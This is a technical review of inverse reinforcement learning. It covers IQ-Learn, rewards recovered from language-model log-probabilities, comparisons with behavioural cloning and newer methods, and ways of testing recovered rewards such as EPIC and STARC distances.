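The endogenous reward was ahead only on chat, and on code it was barely better than chance. Its choices also changed with the instructions, so a user can steer it but can't treat it as a fixed standard. On academic questions, its accuracy was 77% with a prompt describing academic preferences and 30% with one describing entertainment.

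V at the prompt is the same for both responses, so the method ranks them by log-probability alone. The benchmark shows that likelihood can be a good score for some kinds of response, but provides no separate evidence that the logits are meaningful as Q-values. An instruction-tuned model has often had preference training after next-token prediction, so its success is also weak evidence that any model trained on next-token prediction contains such a reward.

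Li, Xu and colleagues then used the endogenous reward of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to train the model by reinforcement learning. Its average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 38.8. They also proved that the loss of return after such training is at most of order Hε, compared with H²ε for the original model. H is the number of tokens, and ε is the largest error in the log-probability of any token after any text, including text absent from the training data. Both are upper bounds, so the new policy isn't guaranteed to be better.

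Training a model on a reward calculated from its own logits can't improve it if the return includes entropy, because the original model is already the best policy for that reward. Li, Xu and colleagues leave entropy out, so the best policy for the reward alone always writes the most likely response. They also add a penalty, with a coefficient of 0.01, on departures from the original model. Ignoring any rescaling of rewards by the training algorithm, the exact optimum with this penalty would raise the original probability of each response to the power of 101 and then renormalise. A response that was 1.1 times as likely as another would become about 15,000 times as likely.

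Much of the improvement may therefore come from concentrating on responses that the original model was already likely to produce. Li, Xu and colleagues compared their results only with the original model sampled at a temperature of 0.6, so a lower temperature or a search for likely responses might have done as well. In their example, the original model's answer drifted into nonsense and Python code as it went on. Total log-probability falls with every token, so this reward also favours short answers, which would help with that fault. They describe their results as initial and warn that training on a model's own reward could amplify its biases.

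Wulfmeier and colleagues had found much less information about reward in the logits of an ordinary fine-tuned model. They computed the rank correlation between the implied reward of complete responses and their task scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that both put the responses in the same order. Ordinary fine-tuning gave correlations between −0.05 and 0.04. Online IQ-Learn gave 0.64 for ROUGE-1 (the overlap of single words with a reference summary) on TLDR, 0.43 for BLEU in translation, and 0.17 for accuracy on GSM8k.

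The two findings are compatible. Wulfmeier and colleagues compared responses to different prompts, so their totals included V at the prompt, which ordinary fine-tuning leaves arbitrary. The IQ-Learn penalty limits this term, which may explain part of the higher correlation. The term cancels in RM-Bench, which compares responses to the same prompt. Comparing several responses to each prompt would show whether the penalty also improves the ranking that likelihood already provides.

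### Reinforcement learning on the recovered reward

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, tested whether rewards from fine-tuning could improve on fine-tuning itself. Unlike the RM-Bench test, theirs started from four pretrained models with no instruction tuning, of between 4 and 8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each one on 100,000 demonstrations, then trained it further by reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reward for each token was

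log π_final(a|s) − log π_half(a|s)

where π_final is the fine-tuned model and π_half is a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning. A token gets a high reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely.

GPT-4o then compared the new policy's responses with those of the fine-tuned model. Across four models and three sets of prompts, the new policy won 55% to 67% of the comparisons, with ties counting as half. It also beat GSIL, another method that learns from demonstrations and the model's own responses, by 1 to 6 points.

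The same experiments contain evidence against the reward that the theory recovers. The table gives win rates on Arena-Hard, the set of difficult prompts. A win rate of 50% would mean no change from fine-tuning.

| Model | log π_final alone | log π_final + V(s) − V(s') | Relative to the halfway copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 46.4% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 44.9% | 52.9% | 55.2% |
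| Mistral-7B | 40.3% | 51.8% | 60.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 48.1% | 56.0% | 58.9% |

Training with the log-probability reward gave worse results than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons across the three prompt sets. Li, Vu and colleagues attribute this to the reward's bias towards short responses, which is largely removed by subtracting the halfway copy's log-probability. The reward from the inverse soft Bellman operator, which keeps the V terms, did better than fine-tuning but worse than the relative reward.

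The middle column is puzzling. With γ = 1 and zero value after the response ends, the V terms cancel over a response, so the first two rewards should favour the same policies. The large difference suggests that the second version also used the halfway copy or treated the end of the response differently.

A theorem in *Beyond Imitation* shows that, with a strongly convex penalty on the reward, the error of the policy bounds the error of the reward. This would be a reason to trust a reward taken from a good clone. However, ordinary fine-tuning is equivalent to IQ-Learn without a penalty, so the bound does not cover rewards from an ordinary fine-tuned model.

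The relative reward is still a practical way to get more out of a fixed set of demonstrations if the user has enough compute to sample from the model during training. Li, Vu and colleagues did not compare it with fine-tuning under IQ-Learn's penalty, which makes sense to try first because it needs no sampling and so takes less compute.

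## Comparing the result with behavioural cloning

An IQ-Learn policy is worth the extra effort only if it does better than a clone trained on the same demonstrations. Published results conflict on whether it does. Garg and colleagues found in 2021 that IQ-Learn did much better than cloning, but it did worse in a 2025 comparison that used their code.

### The 2021 scores

Garg and colleagues trained IQ-Learn online on five MuJoCo tasks, first with a single demonstration. On Humanoid it scored 5,227, close to the expert's 5,313, while GAIL scored 233 and ValueDICE 645. On the other four tasks IQ-Learn reached at least 93% of the expert's return. The table of these results has no column for cloning, but a second table, for ten demonstrations, does:

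| Task | Cloning | GAIL | ValueDICE | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 1,345 ± 422 | 3,322 | 3,399 | 3,529 ± 15 | 3,533 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,701 ± 950 | 4,280 | 4,840 | 5,154 ± 82 | 5,098 |
| Walker2d | 3,730 ± 1,440 | 4,417 | 4,384 | 5,212 ± 85 | 5,274 |
| Ant | 2,272 ± 472 | 3,997 | 4,507 | 4,683 ± 67 | 4,700 |
| Humanoid | 2,057 ± 843 | 372 | 2,001 | 5,288 ± 73 | 5,313 |

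IQ-Learn interacted with the simulator during training and behavioural cloning did not, so its lead over cloning combines the benefit of the method with the benefit of that interaction. GAIL is a better control because it also trains in the simulator, and IQ-Learn outscored it on every task. But GAIL's score of 372 on Humanoid is far below the expert-level result that Ho and Ermon reported, so this comparison probably understates how well GAIL can perform.

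The behavioural cloning baseline may also have performed worse than it could have. Garg and colleagues took their cloning and GAIL code from the Stable Baselines library, and their appendix lists learning rates and entropy coefficients for IQ-Learn but no settings for cloning.

On Atari, IQ-Learn had 20 demonstrations per game:

| Game | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 19 ± 2 | 21 ± 0 |
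| Breakout | 320 ± 72 | 376 ± 34 |
| Space Invaders | 807 ± 102 | 823 ± 272 |
| BeamRider | 3,025 ± 845 | 4,295 ± 1,173 |
| Seaquest | 2,349 ± 342 | 2,393 ± 291 |
| Qbert | 12,940 ± 2,026 | 11,496 ± 1,988 |

Garg and colleagues report that IQ-Learn's normalised scores (0 for random play, 1 for the expert) were three to seven times those of earlier methods such as SQIL. It converged in about 300,000 steps, while GAIL and ValueDICE still played almost at random after a million. These scores are good evidence that the method works with image inputs, but weaker evidence about how it compares with behavioural cloning, since the score table lists only IQ-Learn and the expert.

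### Later comparisons

The contrary result comes from *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, published in October 2025. Its main subject is DAIL, a version of GAIL with a new reward formula. A language model proposed 200 candidate formulas, and the search kept those whose trained policies behaved most like the expert in a small version of Space Invaders. The winner was

r = ½ sigmoid(x) (tanh(x) + 1)

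where x is the logarithm of ρ_E/ρ, as the discriminator estimates it. This reward always lies between 0 and 1. At x = −2, a value typical of nearly random behaviour, it is about 0.002, whereas GAIL's reward is 0.13. DAIL therefore gives the learner almost no credit for poor actions.

An appendix compares DAIL with cloning and with the official IQ-Learn code, using four random seeds. Scores are normalised as before, and the margins are 95% confidence intervals:

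| Method | Ant | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | 0.23 ± 0.04 | 0.09 ± 0.02 | 0.23 ± 0.09 | 0.04 ± 0.01 |
| IQ-Learn | −0.32 ± 0.01 | −0.02 ± 0.00 | 0.02 ± 0.06 | 0.03 ± 0.01 |
| DAIL | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.90 ± 0.01 | 1.72 ± 0.04 | 0.97 ± 0.01 |

IQ-Learn's mean is lower than cloning's on all four tasks, although the difference on Walker2d is within the margin of error. The DAIL paper says that IQ-Learn failed to surpass cloning on three of the four. It cites *Diffusion-Reward Adversarial Imitation Learning* and *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, both from 2024, as having observed the same thing. All three papers introduce competing methods, so IQ-Learn was a baseline in each.

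A negative score means the trained policy did worse than random actions. Since IQ-Learn came within a few per cent of the expert on these tasks in 2021, the runs probably failed to train properly. One possible cause is exploding Q-values, which LS-IQ's bounded targets are meant to prevent. The appendix gives no IQ-Learn settings, so a reader can't tell whether the problem was the method, the settings or how the code was connected to a different simulator. Cloning also did badly, so the lead of 0.23 over 0.02 on Hopper is between two poor policies.

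*Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reports the opposite result on the same kind of task. With one demonstration and five runs, IQ-Learn beat cloning on all five MuJoCo tasks. On Humanoid, cloning scored 418 and IQ-Learn scored 1,848, about a third of the expert's 5,501. Garg and colleagues, by contrast, almost matched their expert with one demonstration.

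On four robotics tasks, cloning was ahead on three:

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze, U-shaped | 8.8 | 3.9 | 35.6 |
| AntMaze, medium | 1.1 | 3.4 | 26.9 |
| AntMaze, large | 1.1 | 0.8 | 11.5 |
| Adroit hand, turning a pen | 44 | −752 | 1,063 |

In the AntMaze tasks, a four-legged robot has to walk through a maze to a goal. The scores are so low that which method scored higher means little. The pen task is more informative for someone with recordings of people, because its data set is labelled as human. With ten demonstrations from that data set, IQ-Learn did far worse than behavioural cloning.

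### Why the rankings change

The three studies overlap on four tasks. Each cell in the table below gives cloning's score, then IQ-Learn's. In the studies with ten demonstrations, scores are scaled so that 0 is random behaviour and 100 is the expert. The middle column gives scores as a percentage of the expert's return.

| Task | Ten full demonstrations, 2021 | One demonstration, 2025 | Ten thinned demonstrations, 2025 |
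|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 49 / 100 | 28 / 61 | 23 / −32 |
| HalfCheetah | 55 / 101 | 2 / 31 | 9 / −2 |
| Hopper | 38 / 100 | 28 / 94 | 23 / 2 |
| Walker2d | 71 / 99 | 7 / 55 | 4 / 3 |

Behavioural cloning's scores vary about as much between studies as the scores of different methods do within one study. Much of this variation is probably due to the amount of data. The experiments in the DAIL paper kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration, so ten runs of 1,000 steps supplied 500 state-action pairs, half as many as one complete run. Garg and colleagues did not thin their MuJoCo demonstrations, so their ten could supply up to 10,000 pairs.

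Thinning the demonstrations has been standard practice since Ho and Ermon, and it makes an easy benchmark harder. It puts cloning at a particular disadvantage, because cloning learns only from the demonstrations, while an online method can also collect data in the states between the recorded ones. Someone with a small set of real demonstrations has no reason to discard 95% of it, so a result on thinned data makes cloning look weaker than it would be in their case.

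The amount of data can't explain all the differences in cloning scores. In the tests of MB-AIL, cloning scored 343 on Humanoid with 64 demonstrations, whereas Garg and colleagues' clone scored 2,057 with ten. The experts and simulators differed, but how the clone was trained could matter just as much. A network with two hidden layers of 256 units has 65,536 weights between those layers alone, so it can easily memorise 500 pairs. The result may therefore depend on weight decay, dropout or when training stops.

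Garg and colleagues saw a similar effect with ValueDICE on HalfCheetah. With one demonstration, ValueDICE's return began to fall after about 100,000 updates, while IQ-Learn's stayed level. Comparing the two at 50,000 updates could therefore give different results from comparing them at 500,000.

The choice of regulariser can even reverse a ranking. The DAIL paper compares DAIL with GAIL on three small arcade games under five treatments of the discriminator. The average normalised scores were:

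| Treatment of the discriminator | DAIL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Weight decay | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Spectral normalisation | 0.80 | 0.32 |

DAIL appears more than twice as good as GAIL with spectral normalisation, but slightly worse without a regulariser. The ranking of cloning and IQ-Learn could also depend on the settings tested. Chen, Zou and colleagues kept each baseline's original settings, apart from batch size and the number of training steps. That treats the methods equally, but settings chosen for one set of experts and tasks may not suit another. For example, their HalfCheetah expert scored 12,266, compared with 5,098 for the expert in 2021.

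### How to run a fair test

Since published scores don't settle the question, anyone choosing between the two methods should compare them on the actual task. A fair comparison has these features:

- The IQ-Learn code first reproduces a published result, such as a return of about 3,500 on Hopper with one demonstration. If it can't, a poor score on the new task shows nothing about the method.
- Both methods train on the same demonstrations, with every recorded step included. If thinning is unavoidable, each remaining step keeps its own next state. Pairing it with the next remaining state would treat 20 steps as one, and at γ = 0.99 the discount would be 0.99 instead of 0.82.
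- Both policies use the same inputs and the same size of network, and each method gets the same number of tuning runs. For cloning, these should cover the learning rate, weight decay and stopping point, judged by the log loss on whole held-out demonstrations.
- Offline IQ-Learn competes with cloning directly. Because its loss is the cloning loss plus a penalty, the clone needs a regulariser too, or the test only shows that regularisation helps. Online IQ-Learn should also face another method that practises, such as SQIL, with the same number of environment steps.
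- Episodes end under the same conditions for both methods and for the expert. The experiments in the DAIL paper ran every MuJoCo episode for 1,000 steps, even after a fall, which removes any advantage a method gets from how it values endings.
- A rule fixed in advance decides which saved policy to test. Picking the one with the highest test return favours methods whose return fluctuates during training.
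- Each random seed uses the same subset of demonstrations for both methods. If the methods were equally good, the chance of one particular method winning on all five seeds would be 1 in 32, or about 3%. With four seeds it would be about 6%.

Return should not be the only measure if the aim is to act like the expert. DAIL scored 1.72 on Hopper, a far higher return than its demonstrator's, which may be welcome but isn't close imitation. The search for DAIL's formula used the Wasserstein distance between the learner's behaviour and the expert's, which measures similarity more directly.

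### Starting from a cloned policy

A cloned policy can also be the starting point for a more elaborate method. Adversarial training usually makes a cloned policy worse at first. Coherent soft imitation learning (CSIL), which Watson, Huang and Heess introduced in 2023, derives its reward from the cloned policy instead of from a discriminator. Chen, Zou and colleagues describe CSIL as fitting a policy by maximum likelihood, extracting a reward from that policy and a reference policy, and then training a policy on the reward.

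The equations for soft values show how a clone can supply a reward. Let π be the clone and μ the reference policy, for example one that acts uniformly at random. Suppose the learner pays a cost of ε log(π'/μ) for using a policy π' that differs from μ. One suitable reward is

r(s,a) = ε log(π(a|s)/μ(a|s))

Subtracting the penalty from the reward leaves ε log(π/π'). Its average over the learner's own actions is −ε times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from π' to π. The clone is therefore already the best policy for this penalised reward, and the first updates should not damage it.

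By the same argument, further training can't improve the clone unless something changes. One possible change is to reduce the penalty for departing from μ in the second stage. For the centred car, the clone's probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. With a uniform μ, ε = 1 in the reward and a penalty weight of 0.5, the best one-step score there is 0.39, compared with zero in a state where the clone acts uniformly. The learner can then score higher by returning to states where the clone is confident. This helps only if the clone is uncertain in unfamiliar states, but an ordinary network may be confident and wrong there.

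Chen, Zou and colleagues included CSIL in their MuJoCo comparison, but the header and the note of their results table label different columns as CSIL. Whichever column is correct, CSIL beat cloning on Walker2d but did worse on Ant, Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Hopper it scored 7 or 26, compared with 1,034 for cloning. CSIL starts from a clone, so it should not finish so far below one. These runs may have begun with a much poorer clone or gone wrong in the second stage, so they are weak evidence against the method itself.

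Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching*, also begin with a policy trained on the demonstrations, in this case a diffusion policy. Their method, LFIRL, uses that policy's score, which is the gradient of log π(a|s) with respect to the action. If the reference policy is uniform and the temperature is 1, then log π = Q − V. Since V does not depend on the action, the score is also the gradient of Q.

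For example, suppose the expert's steering angle in some state has a normal distribution with a mean of 2 degrees and a variance of 1. The score at angle a is −(a − 2), so Q must be −(a − 2)²/2 plus a constant. The slope can't determine the constant, which is the familiar arbitrary level in each state. LFIRL recovers the rest in sequence:

1. Train a Q-network whose slope matches the score, with an extra loss that keeps the expert's action at least a set margin above nearby actions. Then fit V to that network.
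2. Learn an offset for each state that makes the implied rewards, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), small and brings Q close to zero in absorbing states. Then refit V.
3. Train a reward network to predict the implied rewards.

The second step resembles IQ-Learn's reward penalty. But because the first step has already fixed the preferences between actions, this penalty can't move the policy away from the expert, as IQ-Learn's can. However, any mistake in the diffusion policy affects everything that comes after it.

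LFIRL saves time by training each part only once. On the U-shaped maze for a point mass, it took 0.43 hours, including training the diffusion policy, while IQ-Learn took 6.88 hours. On the pen task, LFIRL took 1.71 hours and IQ-Learn took 14.88. Averaged over six tasks, the correlation between recovered and true rewards was 0.77 for LFIRL and 0.53 for IQ-Learn.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues describe LFIRL as fully offline, but it also uses a stored data set of the reference policy's behaviour, which someone with only expert demonstrations would have to collect first. To get a policy for the maze and kitchen tasks, they then trained soft actor-critic on the recovered reward, which takes further practice. Performance depends heavily on some settings. For example, halving the margin in the first step cut the success rate on the U-shaped maze from 98% to 57%. Performance also fell when they used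 a half or a quarter of the demonstrations.

LFIRL's baselines do not include behavioural cloning. The most useful one would have been the diffusion policy, which is trained by cloning and is ready to use after the first part of training. LFIRL did well on some MuJoCo tasks, with a return of 4,933 on Walker2d against the expert's 5,861, but without the diffusion policy's own return it is unclear how much the later steps added. For someone who wants only a policy, the diffusion policy is worth testing before continuing.

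### Other methods without an adversary

Another approach is successor feature matching, the subject of a 2024 paper by Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues that the DAIL paper cites. Successor features are predictions of the discounted sum of chosen features, such as speed or distance from the lane's centre, over the rest of a run. If the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, a learner that matches the expert's average discounted sums also matches its average return, whatever the weights. This learner doesn't need a discriminator, but it can ignore anything the features leave out.

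Chen, Zou and colleagues proposed trust-region reward optimisation, which keeps a separate reward network and limits how far each update can change it. The method tries to increase the gap between the expert's score and that of the best competing policy. This gap equals the expert's log-likelihood up to a constant factor. Computing the best competitor for every candidate reward would be slow, so the method uses the previous policy instead. That policy may no longer be the best competitor under the new reward, which makes the estimate of the gap too optimistic. The method corrects for this by subtracting the largest change in any reward, multiplied by a coefficient C.

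Chen, Zou and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls if C is large enough and policy optimisation is exact. But with three actions, γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, the constant in their theorem is about 1.9 billion. Changing every reward by at most δ can raise the estimate by at most 2δ/(1 − γ), or 200δ here, while the penalty is 1.9 billion times the largest change. If the theorem is applied strictly, the likelihood therefore stays stable because the update that maximises the guaranteed bound leaves the reward unchanged.

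The practical algorithm, PIRO, replaces C with a coefficient that rises when the reward has changed too much and falls when it has changed too little. It runs several rounds of soft actor-critic between reward updates. The theorem does not cover this version, so the case for it depends on the experiments:

| Task | Cloning | IQ-Learn | ML-IRL | PIRO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,632 | 3,590 | 5,383 | 5,967 | 5,926 |
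| Humanoid | 418 | 1,848 | 5,573 | 5,955 | 5,501 |
| Walker2d | 384 | 3,023 | 4,795 | 5,644 | 5,525 |
| Hopper | 1,034 | 3,425 | 3,316 | 3,362 | 3,633 |
| HalfCheetah | 221 | 3,826 | 11,873 | 12,587 | 12,266 |
| Adroit hand, turning a pen | 44 | −752 | −251 | 254 | 1,063 |

Maximum-likelihood inverse reinforcement learning (ML-IRL) alternates single updates of the policy and the reward, without PIRO's limit on reward changes. It achieves most of PIRO's lead over IQ-Learn on the walking tasks, so that lead seems to come mainly from learning an explicit reward rather than from the limit. On the pen task, only PIRO beat cloning, and it reached just a quarter of the expert's return. PIRO took 96 to 178 seconds per iteration, compared with 7 to 57 for IQ-Learn, and it needs fresh rollouts throughout training. It is therefore an option for someone who has a fast simulator and has already tried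 cloning without success.

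## Reading out the recovered reward and testing it

Running an IQ-Learn policy measures how well it performs but not whether the reward recovered from the same Q-function is correct, so the reward has to be tested separately.

### Computing the reward

For each transition (s, a, s'), recorded or simulated, the procedure is:

1. Compute Q(s,a) with the trained network.
2. Compute V(s') as in training, with the same entropy coefficient τ. If the episode has ended, use the value that training gave to the absorbing state.
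3. Subtract to get r(s,a,s') = Q(s,a) − γV(s').
4. For a reward on state-action pairs, average the result over several next states that follow the same s and a.

Garg and colleagues note that the next states can come from the environment or from a model of its dynamics. If the dynamics are deterministic, one next state is enough.

With random dynamics, the reward computed from a single transition, Q(s,a) − γV(s'), can be misleading. Suppose a car is centred in its lane, Q for holding the wheel is 2, and γ is 0.9. Four times in five the car stays centred, where V is 2.17, and the reward is 0.05. One time in five a gust pushes it off-centre, where V is 1, and the reward is 1.10. The worse outcome gets the higher reward because Q(s,a) already averages over both outcomes, so it stays the same while a smaller V(s') is subtracted. The reward for holding the wheel is the probability-weighted average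 of the two, 0.26.

A user can fit a separate network to the computed rewards to avoid supplying a next state each time. Chen, Zhang and colleagues do this in LFIRL, using transitions from both the expert and the reference policy. They clip the rewards at a fixed threshold and divide the errors by a running standard deviation. The division only rescales the loss, but clipping changes the reward and can change which policy is best.

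### The correlations reported in 2021

Garg and colleagues compared the recovered rewards with the true ones using the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two quantities have an exact increasing linear relationship:

| Task | Correlation |
|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.99 |
| Hopper | 0.99 |
| LunarLander | 0.92 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.86 |
| Pong | 0.67 |

Garg and colleagues trained on ten Hopper demonstrations and compared the total recovered reward of each episode with its total true reward. The correlation was 0.90 for GAIL and 0.72 for SQIL. The researchers conclude that IQ-Learn's rewards are almost linear in the true ones and therefore suitable for inverse reinforcement learning.

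A tabular version of IQ-Learn recovered very similar rewards to maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning on a grid world, and was more than three times as fast. This is good evidence that optimising over Q solves the intended problem, but weaker evidence that the recovered reward is the true one, because both methods start from the same principle and could make the same mistake.

### What a correlation of episode totals can miss

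The doubts about CartPole and Hopper below come from reasoning about the tasks' reward rules, not from a published finding. CartPole gives a reward of 1 for every step, so an episode's true return is its length. The total of any positive constant reward, such as 0.3 per step, correlates perfectly with that return. The figure of 0.99 must refer to episode totals, because the true reward never varies and a correlation over single steps would be undefined. It shows that the recovered total grows steadily with episode length, as it would for almost any reward that stayed positive and fairly even.

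Hopper gives a bonus for every step the robot stays upright, plus a reward for forward speed. Suppose five episodes last 200, 400, 600, 800 and 1,000 steps and have true returns of 500, 1,300, 1,900, 2,900 and 3,400. A constant positive reward per step, summed over each episode, has a correlation of 0.996 with these returns, although a robot could maximise it by standing still. Hopper's correlation of 0.99 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the episodes varied in length.

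HalfCheetah episodes all have the same length because they do not end early, so a constant reward would give every episode the same total and could not correlate with the true reward. HalfCheetah's correlation of 0.86 is therefore better evidence than Hopper's 0.99 that the recovered reward tracks the true one. With a correlation of 0.86, a linear fit explains 74% of the variance in the true reward, compared with 45% for Pong.

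A reward can closely match the true reward on expert episodes and still train poor policies. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example called Mirage, a reward designed for a maze in which a point has to go round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage equals the true reward everywhere except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Experts never go there, so the two rewards' totals on expert episodes have a correlation of almost exactly 1. New policies trained on Mirage had an average return of −30.4, compared with −5.2 for policies trained on the true reward.

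Episode totals can also correlate weakly even when two rewards always lead to the same best policy. In another of their tasks, the correlation for two such rewards was only about 0.37, because the episodes began in different states.

### Single transitions and a constant reward

Comparing rewards one transition at a time removes the effect of episode length. The transitions should come from random and half-trained policies as well as the expert. The rewards should also be averaged over next states, or the gust effect will lower the correlation.

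For episode totals, the simplest control is to repeat the calculation with a constant reward of 1 per step. If the constant reward gives a correlation of 0.98 and the recovered reward gives 0.99, the result is very little evidence that the recovered reward is accurate. Cutting all the episodes to the same length is a stricter control, because the constant reward then has the same total in every episode.

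A high correlation over varied transitions is good evidence for the recovered reward, but a low one is not good evidence against it, because raising every Q-value in a state by the same amount changes the rewards without changing the policy. Kang notes that the recovered reward is unique only with a further normalisation, such as fixing the reward of one action in each state.

### EPIC: removing differences that don't matter

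Potential shaping adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to a reward, where Φ is any function of the state. These terms cancel along a run except at the two ends, so the best policy stays the same whatever the dynamics. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change the ordinary best policy either.

Gleave and colleagues' distance, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), ignores both kinds of change. It first replaces each reward R with a canonical version:

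C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + E[γR(s',A,S') − R(s,A,S') − γR(S,A,S')]

S and S' are states and A is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Any shaping in R cancels out of C. The distance between two rewards is √((1 − c)/2), where c is the Pearson correlation between their canonical versions over transitions drawn from a chosen coverage distribution. The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for exact opposites.

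Suppose the car has two states, centred and off-centre, and the true reward is 1 whenever the next state is centred. γ is 0.9, and all four transitions have equal weight. The first candidate doubles the true reward and then adds 10 to Q in the centred state. The second penalises leaving the centre but also rewards staying off-centre.

| Transition | True reward | First candidate | Second candidate |
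|---|---|---|---|
| Centred to centred | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Centred to off-centre | 0 | 10 | −2 |
| Off-centre to centred | 1 | −7 | 0 |
| Off-centre to off-centre | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Correlation with the true reward | | −0.57 | 0.41 |

The plain correlation favours the second candidate, but a car maximising that reward would never return to the centre. Staying off-centre forever gives a total discounted reward of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while returning gives only 0.9 × 10 = 9.

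To find the canonical version of the first candidate, we need its average reward from each state. These averages are 6.5 for centred and −3.5 for off-centre, and the overall average is 1.5. For the first transition, C is 3 + 0.9 × 6.5 − 6.5 − 0.9 × 1.5 = 1. The other values follow in the same way:

| Transition | True reward | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred to centred | 0.5 | 1 | 1.05 |
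| Centred to off-centre | −0.5 | −1 | −1.05 |
| Off-centre to centred | 0.5 | 1 | −0.95 |
| Off-centre to off-centre | −0.5 | −1 | 0.95 |
| Correlation with the true reward | | 1 | 0.05 |
| EPIC distance | | 0 | 0.69 |

EPIC reverses the ranking and finds that the first candidate is equivalent to the true reward.

A small distance also limits regret, the return lost by optimising the wrong reward. Gleave and colleagues prove a bound of 16K‖R‖D/(1 − γ), where D is the distance, ‖R‖ is the root-mean-square size of the true reward, and K measures how poorly the coverage distribution represents the transitions of the best policies. In this example the bound is at least 113D. Regret cannot exceed 10 here, so the bound is informative only if D is below about 0.09.

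The EPIC distance still depends on the choice of transitions. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 on random behaviour and less than 0.001 on expert behaviour, but 0.40 on a mixture of the two. The mixed behaviour often went around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

The log-probabilities that a behavioural clone assigns to actions can serve as another control for IQ-Learn's reward. Adding the potential-shaping term γV(s') − V(s) to the transition reward Q(s,a) − γV(s') gives Q(s,a) − V(s), which equals τ log π(a|s). EPIC therefore gives the transition reward and the policy's own log-probability the same distance from the true reward. If IQ-Learn's reward is no closer to the true reward than the clone's log-probability is, inverse reinforcement learning has not improved on behavioural cloning by this measure.

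### STARC and the role of the dynamics

EPIC draws S' independently of s, so it evaluates rewards on transitions that may be impossible. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) argues that a learned reward can be inaccurate on such transitions, and proposes DARD, a distance that draws next states from the real dynamics. Using log π(a|s) as IQ-Learn's reward can avoid the problem for this reward, because log π(a|s) doesn't depend on the next state. The comparison still needs values of log π(a|s) for actions the expert rarely took.

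Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, also remove differences that depend only on which next state happens to follow. In the gust example, rewards of 0.05 and 1.10 for the two outcomes are equivalent to 0.26 for both, since only their average affects a policy's expected return. EPIC treats these rewards as different. A STARC distance treats them as equal. One version has three steps:

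1. Replace R with the average over next states of R(s,a,s') − V(s) + γV(s'), where V is now the ordinary value, under R, of a fixed policy such as random action.
2. Divide the result by its overall size.
3. Measure the distance between the two standardised rewards.

The distance is zero exactly when both rewards rank all policies in the same order. Skalse and colleagues prove that it bounds worst-case regret from above and below, relative to the range of returns that policies can achieve. EPIC has no such bound, because its guarantee depends on the size of the reward instead of that range.

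Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments with 32 states and four actions, the correlation between distance and regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for this version of STARC. Sampling error is a problem in continuous tasks. In Reacher, the estimated STARC distance between a reward and a shaped copy of it was 0.90, although the true distance is zero. The estimated distance to the reward's exact opposite was 1.71, so the ranking was correct but the absolute values were unreliable.

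STARC needs samples from the dynamics, and its result applies to those dynamics. EPIC's invariance holds for any dynamics, which is useful when the reward is meant for a changed environment. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) addresses how to compare rewards when the data cover few of the possible transitions.

All these comparisons require a true reward, which someone with only demonstrations doesn't have. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing rewards learned with different methods or data instead. For example, a user could train IQ-Learn on each half of the demonstrations. A large distance between the two rewards would show that at least one is wrong. A small distance is encouraging, but both rewards could share the same error.

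### Training a new policy on the reward

The next test freezes the reward and trains a new policy on it from random weights. We can measure success without a true reward if the task has a visible outcome, such as whether the car stays in its lane. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, call it a relearning failure when this training fails. They studied rewards learned from preferences and found that the design of the reward model and the mix of trajectories in the data could affect how severe these failures were.

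Rewards learned from demonstrations can fail in the same way. Gleave and colleagues tested adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a reward against a policy much as GAIL does, in the maze task. The last two columns give the true return of new policies, and the distances use the mixture of expert and random behaviour:

| Reward | EPIC distance | Policy trained alongside it | New policy, same maze | New policy, wall moved |
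|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.00 | | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Regression on true rewards | 0.03 | | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Preferences | 0.06 | | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| AIRL, reward on states | 0.40 | −5.4 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| AIRL, reward on states and actions | 0.89 | −5.1 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

The policies trained alongside AIRL's rewards did about as well as policies trained on the true reward, but new policies trained on AIRL's rewards failed badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the rewards were reasonable only on the transitions the original policies took.

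A good IQ-Learn policy is therefore only weak evidence that the recovered reward is good. Garg and colleagues ran IQ-Learn on an arm reaching for a randomly placed target, and online returns rose from 271 with one demonstration to 926 with 50, against about 990 for the expert. They attribute the improvement to a reward that generalises over targets. But they measured the return of the policy from the same run, so training a new policy on the frozen reward would test that explanation better.

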